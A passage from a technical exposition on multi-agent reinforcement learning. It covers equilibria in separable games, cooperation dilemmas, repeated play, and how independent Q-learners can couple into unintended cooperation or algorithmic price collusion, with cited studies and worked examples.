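In the matching game at a low temperature, two independent softmax agents had three resting points. With an action-separable Q, there is only one, but a unique resting point can still be bad if the agents have different rewards. Game theory has several notions of a resting point, or equilibrium. They are easiest to compare in a one-step game, which we can get from the joint Qs by fixing a state and treating the Q-values there as payoffs.

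In a Nash equilibrium, the agents choose independently and none can raise its expected payoff by changing its policy alone. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action from a distribution known to everyone and privately tells each agent its own action. After hearing its action, no agent expects to gain by choosing another. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each agent must decide before the draw whether to follow the mediator or commit to one fixed action, and no fixed action has a higher expected payoff than following. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated one. In a logit equilibrium, each agent plays a softmax over its expected payoffs against the others' actual policies.

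### Teams

If a team's payoff is f₁(a₁) + … + fₙ(aₙ), every Nash equilibrium is a team optimum. When the other agents' policies are fixed, agent i's expected payoff from action aᵢ is fᵢ(aᵢ) plus the expected sum of the other agents' terms, which aᵢ can't affect. In equilibrium, agent i therefore gives positive probability only to actions that maximise fᵢ. This is true of every agent, so every joint action played in equilibrium maximises each term and hence the sum.

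If the joint value function is not a sum of per-agent terms, a team can get stuck in a suboptimal equilibrium. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. The mixed difference is 3, so the payoff is not such a sum. If both choose B, an agent that switches alone lowers the payoff from 1 to 0, so both stay, even though the team would earn 2 if both switched. There is also an equilibrium in which each agent chooses A with probability ⅓. Both options then have an expected payoff of ⅔, which is less than the team earns when both choose A or both choose B.

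Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, measure such losses by the price of anarchy, which is the agents' total value under a policy divided by the largest possible total. It is 1 for every equilibrium of a separable team game with positive payoffs. In the game with payoffs 2, 1 and 0, it is ½ when both agents choose B and ⅓ in the randomised equilibrium.

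Separability is sufficient for this result but not necessary. The table with rows 0, 1 and 1, 8 is not separable, but each agent's second action is better whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is the best entry. IGM is too weak to guarantee the result. The table with rows 8, −12 and −12, 0 satisfies IGM, but both agents playing their second action is an equilibrium with value 0 instead of 8. In the corridor game, both joint actions worth 6 are equilibria, and so is the pair of policies in which each robot enters the corridor with probability ¼, which has an expected value of 4.5.

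### Agents with their own rewards

Now let each agent have its own payoff, and let every payoff be action-separable:

uᵢ(a) = gᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} eᵢⱼ(aⱼ).

Here gᵢ is agent i's own-action term, and eᵢⱼ is the externality that agent j's action imposes on agent i. If agent i switches from aᵢ to a′, its payoff changes by gᵢ(a′) − gᵢ(aᵢ), whatever the others do. Its best replies are therefore always the maximisers of gᵢ, and all of the equilibrium concepts simplify:

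- **Nash.** Each agent gives positive probability only to maximisers of its own term. Conversely, any independent choices among maximisers form a Nash equilibrium.
- **Correlated.** When the mediator tells agent i to play aᵢ, the agent may learn something about the others' actions, but that doesn't change what it gains by switching. The mediator can therefore recommend only maximisers.
- **Coarse correlated.** Committing to a maximiser gains max gᵢ minus the average of gᵢ under the mediator's draws. This is positive unless every draw gives agent i a maximiser.
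- **Logit.** As in a team, the others' terms cancel in the softmax, so the only solution is πᵢ(aᵢ) ∝ exp(gᵢ(aᵢ)/τ).

If every agent has a single best action, the Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are all the same joint action. With ties, a mediator may correlate the agents' choices among their best actions. Ties can also matter for payoffs, because an agent may be indifferent between two actions that affect another agent very differently.

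In general games, coarse correlated equilibria can be much less sensible. The table shows one agent's payoffs in a symmetric game with three actions.

| Own action | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |

A is better than C against every action of the other agent. But suppose a mediator picks A, B or C with equal probability and tells both agents to play it. An agent that follows the mediator earns 0.97 on average, while one that commits to A earns 0.67 and one that commits to B or C earns less. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which both agents play C a third of the time. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because an agent told to play C would switch to A. Garrido-Merchán warns that no-regret learners, for which no fixed action would have done better on average in hindsight, reach coarse correlated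 equilibria when they play each other but are often credited with reaching correlated ones. When payoffs are separable, the two kinds of equilibrium are the same.

### Why the equilibrium can be bad

The donation game is a simple example. Each of two agents can give up 1 to give the other 3. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns −1 and the defector earns 3. Each agent's own-action term is −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so mutual defection is the only Nash, correlated, or coarse correlated equilibrium.

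Two softmax learners at temperature 1 that each learn from their own reward cooperate with probability e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.27, because cooperating lowers the cooperator's own reward by 1. If both learn from the sum of the two rewards, cooperating raises that sum by 3 − 1 = 2, and each cooperates with probability e²/(1 + e²) = 0.88.

| Temperature | Cooperation, own reward | Payoff each | Cooperation, summed reward | Payoff each |
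|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 1.24 |

When each agent learns from its own reward, both earn more as the temperature rises, because each agent's mistakes benefit the other. Lowering the temperature, which normally sharpens a policy, moves them closer to the worst symmetric outcome.

To find the source of the loss, add up all the payoffs and collect the terms that depend on each agent's action:

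W(a) = Σᵢ fᵢ(aᵢ), with fᵢ(aᵢ) = gᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} eⱼᵢ(aᵢ).

Joint welfare W is also a sum of per-agent terms fᵢ, but each fᵢ includes agent i's effect on the others. In equilibrium, each agent maximises gᵢ, whereas maximising W requires each to maximise fᵢ. If agent i's equilibrium action is aᵢ\*, the total welfare loss is Σᵢ [max fᵢ − fᵢ(aᵢ\*)]. In the donation game, the loss is 2 per agent, or 4 in total. The price of anarchy is less informative here because adding 1 to every payoff changes it from 0/4 to 2/6 without changing anyone's incentives, while the loss remains 4.

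If there are no externalities, fᵢ = gᵢ, and if the designer rewards each agent for its effect on the others, the agent learns fᵢ. In both cases the separate learners reach the welfare optimum at any temperature near zero, and the softmax probabilities also agree. Nash equilibria need only a weaker condition. Even with externalities, they are optimal as long as the actions that are best for each agent are also best for the group. For example, if the gift in the donation game were worth only 0.5 to the recipient, defecting would be best for both the agent and the pair.

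A separable game is also a potential game, meaning that whenever one agent alone switches actions, a single function shared by all agents changes by exactly that agent's gain. Here the function is Φ(a) = g₁(a₁) + … + gₙ(aₙ). In the donation game, Φ is minus the number of cooperators and W is twice the number of cooperators, so an algorithm that increases Φ moves steadily away from the welfare optimum.

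### Separable games in social psychology

Psychologists studied such payoffs in the 1960s as a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. Dawes (1974), in *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making*, calls a two-player dilemma separable if the gain from defecting is the same whether the other player cooperates or defects. This is the mixed-difference test applied to a player's payoff table. Dawes credits the term to work that three groups published independently between 1966 and 1968. In Dawes's example, a player gets 9 for defecting alone, 6 if both cooperate, 3 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. An experimenter can describe the same game without a table by offering each player a choice between taking 3 and having 6 given to the other player.

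*Separable Games* (Hamburger, 1969) used the same idea to explain why two-person games that players control continuously on an oscilloscope lead to behaviour like that in the prisoner's dilemma. Hamburger calls a game separable if each player's payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on one player's choice. Players can then move at different times, since each move has its own payoff. Hamburger notes that Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, isn't separable and can't be staggered. Suppose each driver gets 3 if both swerve, 4 for going straight alone, 1 for swerving alone and 0 in a crash. Going straight instead of swerving then gains 1 if the other driver swerves and loses 1 if the other goes straight, so the payoff can't be split into a separate part for each driver's choice.

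Dawes extends the dilemma to larger groups. In one game, three people each put a blue or a red poker chip in an envelope. A blue chip earns its owner $1. A red chip earns its owner $2 and costs each of the other two $1. Red is better by $1 whatever the others do, but if everyone chooses red, nobody gets anything. Dawes proves that three descriptions of such games are equivalent:

- Every player plays a separable prisoner's dilemma against each other player at the same time.
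- The payoffs for cooperating and for defecting are straight lines of equal slope in the number of cooperators.
- Each defector gains an amount d, and the group shares a fine of d + λ equally, where λ is the group's net loss.

The last description shows that the problem grows with group size. A defector in a group of N gains d − (d + λ)/N. For the poker chips, d = 2 and λ = 1, so the gain is 1 with three players and 1.9 with thirty. Separate softmax learners at temperature 1 would choose blue with probability 0.27 in the group of three and 0.13 in the group of thirty. If they learned from the summed payoff, the probability would be 0.73 in both groups, because each red chip costs the group $1 whatever its size.

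Some commons dilemmas are not separable. Dawes describes a pasture that supports ten bulls of 1,000 pounds each, one per owner. An owner who adds another bull reduces the weight of every bull to 900 pounds and gains 800 pounds. If each further bull reduced every bull's weight by another 100 pounds, a second owner who added one would gain only 700 pounds, so the mixed difference would be −100. Dawes's algebraic version has no such interaction because the fine is a fixed amount per defection.

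Constants can move between the terms of a sum without changing the total, and psychologists have tested whether people respond to such shifts. Dean Pruitt gave participants decomposed prisoner's dilemmas, which list what each choice gives the chooser and the other player. Compared with the payoff table, two versions produced more cooperation and another produced less. *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, a later experiment by Keiffer and Deutsch (1967), used three splits of one table. In that table, each player gains 10 cents if both choose green and loses 10 if both choose red. If only one chooses red, that player gains 20 and the other loses 20. Six people played each version against each type of programmed partner for 30 rounds.

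| Presentation | Green gives you / the other | Red gives you / the other | Green choices, partner always green | Green choices, partner always red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff table | – | – | 17.2 | 8.0 |
| Split 1 | 0 / 10 | 10 / −20 | 5.7 | 9.5 |
| Split 2 | −10 / 20 | 0 / −10 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| Split 3 | 10 / 0 | 20 / −30 | 26.2 | 9.5 |

Choosing red gains a player 10 in every version, so the equilibria and the softmax probabilities are the same in all four. But when the partner always cooperated, participants cooperated more than four times as often with split 3 as with split 1. Keiffer and Deutsch suggest that red looks greedy in split 3 because it visibly lowers the other player's payoff by 30, but they had no data to test this. The groups were small, but the result is a reason to apply the equilibrium proofs only to agents that care solely about their own payoffs.

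### Repeated play

If the same agents meet again and remember what happened, the history becomes part of the state and each agent can respond to the others' past actions. Suppose two agents play the donation game forever with a discount factor of 0.9, where aᵢ is 1 if agent i cooperates and 0 if it defects.

Suppose agent 2 copies agent 1's last move, while agent 1's later moves follow a plan that ignores the past. If agent 1 cooperates now, it pays 1 and receives 3 at the next step, so cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 more than defecting:

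Q₁ = 1.7a₁ + 3a₂ + constant.

The joint Q is still additive in the actions, because agent 2's next move depends only on agent 1's action. But cooperating is now best against a partner who copies, whereas defecting is best in the one-step game. If both agents copy each other, they swap moves at every step and Q₁ = 8.95a₁ + 11.05a₂, which is additive for the same reason as with the copying lamps.

Two copiers who start by cooperating are in a Nash equilibrium, since neither can do better than to cooperate forever. But a copier answers a defection with a defection, and against another copier it loses 1.7 by doing so, so after a mistake it would do better to cooperate. It is also a Nash equilibrium for both agents to defect whatever happened before, because cooperating would not lead the other agent to cooperate. The repeated game therefore has both good and bad equilibria, although the one-step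 game has only one equilibrium.

Other strategies make the Q-values inseparable. Suppose both agents cooperate until one of them defects, after which both defect forever. Cooperating forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 to each agent. Before any defection, agent 1's Q-values are as follows.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 | −1 |
| defects | 3 | 0 |

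The mixed difference is 20 − 3 + 1 + 0 = 18. All of it comes from future rewards, because future cooperation requires both agents to cooperate now, just as opening the door required both robots to press. Neither action is always best any more. Agent 1 should cooperate if it expects agent 2 to cooperate with probability above 1/18, and defect otherwise.

A team with separable payoffs can still reach a poor equilibrium if its members respond to the past. Suppose two robots in separate rooms each choose at every step to work fast, work slowly or smash a parcel, which earns the team 2, 1 or −10 per robot. With a discount factor of 0.9, the team earns at most 40 in total, by always working fast. But suppose both robots follow this rule: work slowly if at the last step both worked slowly or both smashed, and otherwise smash. Once both are working slowly, they continue to do so, and the team earns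 2 per step, or 20 in total. If one robot speeds up, the team earns 3 at once, but both robots smash a parcel at the next step, and the total falls to 1.2. If one robot then refuses to smash, it triggers another round of smashing, and the total from that step falls from −2 to −9.8. Neither robot can do better by changing only its own policy, so working slowly is an equilibrium, though it earns half the optimum.

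Keiffer and Deutsch also paired participants with a partner who copied their last move. With the ordinary payoff table, choosing green against this partner lowers the current payoff by 10 and raises the next by 30. Participants chose green 21.7 times out of 30 against this partner, 17.2 against the one who always chose green, and 8.0 against the one who always chose red. Their choices changed with the partner's strategy in the direction that the repeated game predicts. However, they still chose green more than half the time against the partner who always chose green, even though each green choice lowered their payoff by 10 and brought no later gain.

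### Games with many states

The result for teams extends to games with many states if the policies depend only on the current state. Suppose π is such a joint policy and no agent can gain by changing its own policy, whatever state the game starts from. If Q^π is action-separable, the one-step proof applies in every state, so π always takes joint actions that maximise Q^π. Then V^π(s) = max over a of Q^π(s, a) in every state, which is the optimality equation, so π is optimal for the team. With additive rewards and additive transitions, Q^π is action-separable for every π, so every equilibrium of this kind is a team optimum. The robots that smash parcels aren't a counterexample, because their rule depends on what both robots did at the last step, and the state can't record both moves at once when transitions are additive.

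The one-step results settle less when agents have their own rewards. With additive rewards and transitions, agent i's own-action term is again its part of the reward plus the discounted continuation value Vᵢ^π, weighted by its part of the transition probabilities. Agent i can ignore the others' current actions when choosing its own, but not their later policies, because Vᵢ^π depends on them. Sayin (2023) notes in *Decentralized Learning for Stochastic Games* that, in stochastic games generally, the one-step game in each state changes as the agents change their strategies and need not have the structure of the immediate rewards.

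Independent transitions avoid this problem if every agent's payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on one agent's state and action, and the other agents use local policies. Agent i then can't influence the parts of its payoff that depend on other agents at any step, so its best reply is the optimal policy of its own one-agent problem, whatever local policies the others choose. The equilibrium in local policies can still be bad, since each agent ignores its effect on the others' payoffs.

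The optimal deterministic policies that Raghavan and colleagues found for additive two-player zero-sum games depend only on the current state. The same policies are optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 and for the long-run average reward. If the rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor are rational, so is the value of the game. A finite algorithm finds this value. In each round, player 1 picks the best action in each state by its own term, player 2 solves the resulting one-agent problem, and player 1 updates its continuation values. The algorithm stops because player 1's policy improves in each round until it is optimal, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies.

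If the rewards aren't opposed, there may be no equilibrium of this simple kind. Raghavan and colleagues give an example with four states and a discount factor of ½. The players make choices only in state 1, where each has two actions, and once the game reaches any other state, it stays there. The table shows their long-run payoffs from state 1 if each player always repeats the same action there.

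| Player 1 | Player 2 plays 1 | Player 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| plays 1 | 2, 2 | 4.67, 2.53 |
| plays 2 | 1.71, −6.29 | 4.77, −6.31 |

In every cell, one of the players wants to switch. If both play 1, player 2 switches to 2. Player 1 then switches to 2, player 2 goes back to 1, and player 1 goes back to 1.

This happens because of the own-action terms. Player 1's first action leads to a state worth 6 with probability ½, so its term is ½ × ½ × 6 = 1.5. Its second action earns 1 and returns the game to state 1 with probability ¼, so its term is 1 + V₁/8, where V₁ is player 1's value of state 1. The second action is better exactly when V₁ is above 4. Player 2's current action doesn't affect this comparison, but player 2's policy does, because it determines whether V₁ is about 2 or about 4.7. Similarly, player 2 prefers its second action when V₂ is above −6. The only equilibrium with policies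 that depend on the current state makes both players indifferent, so V₁ = 4 and V₂ = −6, which gives probabilities of 1/33 for player 1's first action and 5/21 for player 2's. If player 1 always played its first action and player 2 always played its second, both would do better, earning 4.67 and 2.53.

Raghavan and colleagues show that any equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, has a counterpart with the same payoffs in which each player uses at most two actions in each state. Player 1 is indifferent among the actions it mixes, so changing its mixture over those actions preserves the equilibrium as long as its average contribution to player 2's value in each state stays the same. Two actions are enough for this because any weighted average of several numbers is also a weighted average of two of them. Stationary equilibria always exist in discounted games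 with finitely many states and actions. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (2021) traces results for additive games with finite action sets and more general state spaces back to the 1970s and 1980s.

An equilibrium without randomisation may not exist. Potters, Raghavan and Tijs investigate in *Pure equilibrium strategies for stochastic games via potential functions* whether potential functions for auxiliary one-shot games can guarantee one. A potential for the one-step game in each state isn't enough. Additive games always have such a potential, the sum of the own-action terms, but the four-state game has no equilibrium in which both players use a fixed action. In that game, the potential changes whenever the players' policies change V₁ or V₂.

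Thuijsman and Raghavan (1997) prove in *Perfect Information Stochastic Games and Related Classes* that equilibria without randomisation exist again when players can remember past play. The result holds for any number of players with additive rewards and transitions who care about the long-run average reward. The players follow an agreed plan and punish anyone who departs from it. The future then depends on whether everyone complied, as with the agents that defect forever after one defection, so the Q-values under these strategies generally have interaction terms even though the rewards and transitions have none.

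## Do independent learners actually reach those equilibria?

Whether agents reach an equilibrium depends on how they learn. An independent learner sees its own actions and payoffs and treats the other agents as part of its environment. If transitions are independent and each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, ordinary Q-learning finds the learner's best policy, provided the learner keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace.

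Externalities make this harder. In a separable game, they never change which action is best for an agent, but they are part of every payoff it sees. Teammates who see only the total reward have the same problem, because each other's terms then act as externalities. To isolate the effect, suppose the agents repeat a one-step game with payoffs uᵢ(a) = gᵢ(aᵢ) + eᵢ(a₋ᵢ), where eᵢ is the total externality on agent i, and that earlier rounds affect their choices only through what they have learned.

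### Learners with vanishing regret

An agent's regret for a fixed action is what it would have earned by always playing that action, minus what it did earn, with the other agents' actual play held fixed. In a separable game, both totals contain the same externalities, so these cancel. After T rounds, the average regret for the best fixed action is

max gᵢ − (1/T) Σₜ gᵢ(aᵢᵗ),

where aᵢᵗ is the agent's action in round t. Suppose the agent's best action beats its second best by Δ. Each round in which it plays anything else adds at least Δ/T to the average regret, so the share of such rounds is at most the average regret divided by Δ. In the donation game, where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other agent 3, the average regret is exactly the share of rounds in which the agent cooperated. If it goes to zero, the agent ends up defecting almost always, whatever algorithm the other agent uses.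 In a general game, vanishing regret for all the agents only brings their average joint play close to the coarse correlated equilibria.

The guarantee has to hold for any sequence of payoffs. Some versions of the EXP3 algorithm provide such a guarantee, even though the agent sees only the payoff of the action it played. EXP3 chooses actions at random and divides each payoff by the probability of the chosen action. On average, every action then gets credit for what it would have earned in that round, including those the agent didn't play.

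The UCB algorithm has a weaker guarantee. It picks the action whose average payoff so far, plus a bonus for being rarely tried, is highest. Its average regret vanishes if each action's payoffs come from a fixed distribution. Two identical copies playing the donation game break that assumption. They start alike and receive the same payoffs, so they choose the same action in every round. Each copy earns 2 whenever it cooperates and 0 whenever it defects, so both come to cooperate almost always, with an average regret close to 1.

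### Softmax learners that update every estimate at the same speed

In a repeated one-step game, a Q-learner keeps one estimate Q(a) per action. After playing a and earning r, it sets

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [r + γ max Q − Q(a)],

where α is the learning rate and max Q is the largest of its current estimates. The other estimates stay as they are.

Now consider an idealised learner that moves all its estimates continuously, each towards the payoff that the action would earn on average against the others' current policies:

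dQᵢ(a)/dt = α [gᵢ(a) + E[eᵢ] + γ max Qᵢ − Qᵢ(a)].

The expected externality E[eᵢ] and the term γ max Qᵢ are the same for every action. They cancel when we subtract the equation for one action b from the equation for another action a, so the gap d = Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(b) follows

dd/dt = α [gᵢ(a) − gᵢ(b) − d].

The other agents no longer appear in this equation, so whatever they do, the gap approaches gᵢ(a) − gᵢ(b) exponentially. This holds for any discount factor. Softmax probabilities depend only on such gaps, so the agents' policies converge to the logit equilibrium. With α = 0.01, an agent in the donation game that starts with equal Q-values comes within 1% of the correct gap after about 460 steps.

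A real learner can imitate this by taking larger steps for actions it rarely plays. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, describe this variant, called frequency-adjusted Q-learning. It multiplies the learning rate by β/π(a), capped at 1, where π(a) is the probability of the action and β is a small constant. They also point out that a well-known 2003 analysis implicitly assumed that all estimates change at every step. Its equations therefore describe the frequency-adjusted variant instead of ordinary Q-learning, and some later work overlooked the difference.

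*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* has a similar formula for learners that explore with probability ε and otherwise take their best-looking action. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) considers a learner that plays against a copy of itself and updates both estimates. Let R be the payoff if both cooperate, T the payoff for defecting alone, S for cooperating alone and P if both defect. While both copies prefer cooperation, its estimate moves relative to that of defection towards

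(1 − ε/2)(R − T) + (ε/2)(S − P),

and mutual cooperation is stable only if this is positive. In the donation game, both R − T and S − P equal −1, so the expression is −1 at every exploration rate and cooperation can't last. In a game where two hunters need each other to catch a stag, with R = 8, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, the expression is 5.65 at ε = 0.1. Cooperation is then stable, and so is defection.

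### Why ordinary Q-learners can miss the equilibrium

An ordinary Q-learner updates an action's estimate only when it plays that action, so its estimates for different actions can reflect the externality at different times. Suppose an agent in the donation game uses the last payoff of each action as its estimate. If the other agent also cooperated the last time it cooperated, and also defected the last time it defected, its estimates are 2 for cooperation and 0 for defection, although defecting earns 1 more whatever the other agent does. If it picks the action with the higher estimate, it will now cooperate.

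For a learner with γ = 0 whose starting values have faded, each estimate is the action's own term plus a weighted average of the externality over the rounds in which the agent played that action. Let m_C be the weighted share of the agent's cooperative rounds in which the other agent cooperated too, and m_D the same share for its defecting rounds. Then

Q(D) − Q(C) = 1 − 3 (m_C − m_D).

If the other agent's policy were fixed, m_C and m_D would be equal on average, and defection would correctly look better by 1. If m_C exceeds m_D by more than one third, the learner wrongly ranks cooperation above defection.

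Such a reversal is possible only if the externality varies by more than the gap between the agent's own terms. If the gift were worth only 0.5 to the other agent, no pattern of timing could make cooperation look better, because defecting would still lead by at least 1 − 0.5. Defecting would then also be best for the pair. So in this game, timing can mislead a learner with γ = 0 only when mutual cooperation gives more reward than mutual defection.

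### Spontaneous coupling

m_C can stay above m_D only if the agents' choices move together, even though neither can see the other. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows how this happens in a game where two agents each have $2 and choose whether to invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally. Both earn 2g if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor earns g and the other earns 2 + g.

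These payoffs are additive because, whatever the other agent does, investing costs the investor 2 − g and gives the other agent g. With g = 1.5, the investor loses 0.5 and the other agent gains 1.5, which is the donation game at half scale with a constant of 2 added.

Banchio and Mantegazza simulated pairs of ε-greedy Q-learners with ε = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9. All initial Q-value estimates were higher than any value attainable in the game. The agents learned mutual defection only when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated most of the time and occasionally defected for short periods.

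The cycle starts with both agents cooperating. Each defects by chance in 5% of rounds and gets a high payoff, so its estimate for defection slowly rises above its estimate for cooperation. One agent then switches to defection, which lowers the other's payoff from cooperating, so the other switches too. Once both defect, the estimate for defection falls quickly because both agents play it nearly all the time. The estimate for cooperation barely moves because they try it in only 5% of rounds, and it still reflects the time when both cooperated. Soon cooperation looks better to both agents again, and they return to it almost together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this statistical link between the agents' estimates spontaneous coupling. It involves no punishment, since the learners keep no record of past play.

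To predict when coupling occurs, they replace the random updates by their averages in continuous time and assume that both agents start with the same estimates. A state in which the agents keep returning to cooperation exists only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

The fraction (2 − g)/g is the reward an agent loses by cooperating divided by the size of the gift. It doesn't include the discount factor, so even completely short-sighted learners can couple. All starting points lead to defection above the threshold, but below it some lead to the cooperative cycle instead. The last column of the table uses the paper's formula to calculate the share of time in which both agents prefer cooperation.

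| Growth factor g | Gift divided by cost | Exploration needed to rule out coupling | Time preferring cooperation in the cycle, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 18% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 42% | 97% |
| 1.8 | 9 | 67% | 99% |

In the donation game, learners that explore 10% of the time and enter the cycle each earn 1.85 per round, compared with the 0.1 they would earn if they preferred defection throughout. Researchers usually set the exploration rate to 10% or less, far below the 42% that would be needed. When the starting values are unequal, the averaged equations behave chaotically, but their long-run averages are similar.

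Agents that always act alike experience only outcomes in which both take the same action, so for each action, each agent learns its own term plus the externality the other agent imposes on it by taking that action. With symmetric payoffs, this sum is the action's contribution to joint welfare, which explains why coupled learners lean towards the welfare optimum and away from the equilibrium. This benefits the two agents, but if they are competing firms and cooperation means high prices, it harms their customers.

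Letting exploration fade out does not guarantee the equilibrium either. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) studies simple Q-learners and related algorithms in the limit as the players stop experimenting after sufficient exploration. Whether they learn to cooperate or defect depends on the learning rate and the payoffs, through an explicit formula.

Coupling also requires the agents to move at the same time. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) simulates two firms whose Q-learners each choose among 20 prices. Each firm revises its price at random times, and the other firm revises at the same time with probability q. The paper's collusion index is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits. The index is high when q is near 1 and there is little exploration. With independent timing, it is about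 as low as under competition. If one firm returns to a high price alone, the other is still charging a low one, so the first firm learns at once that the high price doesn't pay.

Conjeaud and colleagues test this explanation with two prices. The firms first revised their prices together 100,000 times and alternated between high and low prices. When the researchers made the timing independent, the firms soon charged low prices most of the time. Their demand model isn't additive, so the gain from a price cut depends on the rival's price, but the explanation doesn't depend on this. In a separate experiment, firms that could see their rival's current price still colluded with independent timing because they had learned to punish price cuts, a repeated-game strategy for which the Q-values need not be separable.

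The problem extends beyond Q-learning. *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) studies bandit algorithms, which learn from experience which of several actions gives the highest reward. The algorithms play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with no information about the game, and they can often learn to cooperate. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, it matters how often the algorithms play the same action, as the two copies of UCB always do.

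### Softmax learners that never settle

An ordinary softmax Q-learner also updates only the action it plays. If we average over its random choices, the estimate for action a changes by

α π(a) [expected payoff of a + γ max Q − Q(a)]

per step, so estimates of rare actions move slowly. Goll and colleagues show that this changes how learning behaves without changing where it could stop. At a rest point every bracket is zero, so the factor π(a) is irrelevant there, and the only rest point in a separable game is still the logit equilibrium. The factor does affect whether learners that are close to the rest point move towards it or away from it.

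The example is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, which is not quite additive. With a learning rate of 0.01 and temperature 1, learners with γ = 0 settle around the rest point, where each cooperates with probability 0.227. At γ = 0.8 they end up oscillating permanently unless their starting policies are identical. In one run, the learners started by cooperating with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, appeared to converge on mutual cooperation and stayed there for about two million steps before cooperation broke down and the oscillations began. These long cooperative phases didn't appear when the estimates started at the highest value the game allows.

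The donation game can be used to check whether additive payoffs prevent the oscillations. Let p be the probability of cooperation at the rest point, and let x and y be the differences between the two agents' estimates, x for cooperation and y for defection. Close to the rest point, these differences change at the rates

dx/dt = α p [−x + γy − k(x − y)]

dy/dt = α (1 − p) [−(1 − γ)y − k(x − y)],

where k = 3p(1 − p)/τ measures how strongly a change in one agent's estimates affects the other agent's payoff. For a small learning rate, the differences die out only if

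γ < 1 − k + (1 + k) p/(1 − p).

If the discount factor is larger, the agents drift away from the equilibrium even if they start almost there. The same calculation with Goll and colleagues' payoffs gives a critical discount factor of 0.75, the value they report.

| Temperature | Cooperation at the rest point | Rest point unstable if γ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
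| 1 | 0.27 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.38 | never |

Additive payoffs therefore do not guarantee that ordinary softmax Q-learners converge. With γ = 0.9, the equilibrium is stable at temperature 1 and unstable at 0.5. A larger externality makes the equilibrium less stable. If the gift were worth 10 instead of 3, the equilibrium at temperature 0.5 would be unstable at every discount factor, including zero.

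The instability comes from the term +ky in the second equation. Suppose agent 1 values defection slightly more than agent 2 does. Agent 1 then cooperates less and agent 2 cooperates more, so agent 1's payoffs rise. Because agent 1 mostly defects, most of this rise goes into its estimate for defection, which increases the difference between the agents. Its estimate for cooperation would rise just as much if it tried cooperation as often.

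### Correcting the estimates

Banchio and Mantegazza trace coupling to unequal learning speeds. They prove that a learner that updates all its actions' estimates at the same relative speed learns its dominant action, the one that is best whatever the others do. This holds whatever algorithms the other agents use, as long as everyone keeps exploring. If the best reply is always unique, continued exploration isn't needed. In a separable game where each agent has a single best action, that action is dominant and is always the unique best reply. The proof covers a broad class of algorithms that they call "separable", which here refers to the update rule rather than the payoffs.

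One way to equalise the speeds is to update every estimate after each round, using what the other actions would have earned. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares pricing algorithms that do this with algorithms that learn only about the price they charged. When the algorithms gave no weight to future profits, updating all estimates led to competitive prices. Banchio and Mantegazza confirm the contrast in a simplified market with prices of 0.5 and 2, where choosing the lower price earns a firm 0.25 more against a high-priced rival and 0.625 more against a low-priced one. Because these gains differ, the payoffs aren't additive, so coupling is not limited to separable games.

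Agents don't have to work out the payoffs of actions they didn't take if whoever runs the market supplies them. An auction organiser, for example, can tell every bidder afterwards what a different bid would have won and cost. Google's display advertising auctions report the minimum bid that would have won, which is enough to work out these payoffs when a single item is sold. Supplying the payoffs also works in a separable game, but an agent that could compute them without help would already know the differences between its own terms, so it would have nothing left to learn.

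If nobody can supply the missing payoffs, an agent can still use the frequency adjustment, EXP3's division by the action's probability, or batch learning. In batch learning, the agents hold their policies fixed for many rounds, average each action's payoffs and only then update, so all the estimates reflect the same behaviour by the other agents. Goll and colleagues cite evidence that batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 rounds bring the learning close to the idealised equations.

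### Games with many states

When the game has several states, an agent's continuation values also change as the other agents learn. Four convergence results handle this, each for a different learning rule.

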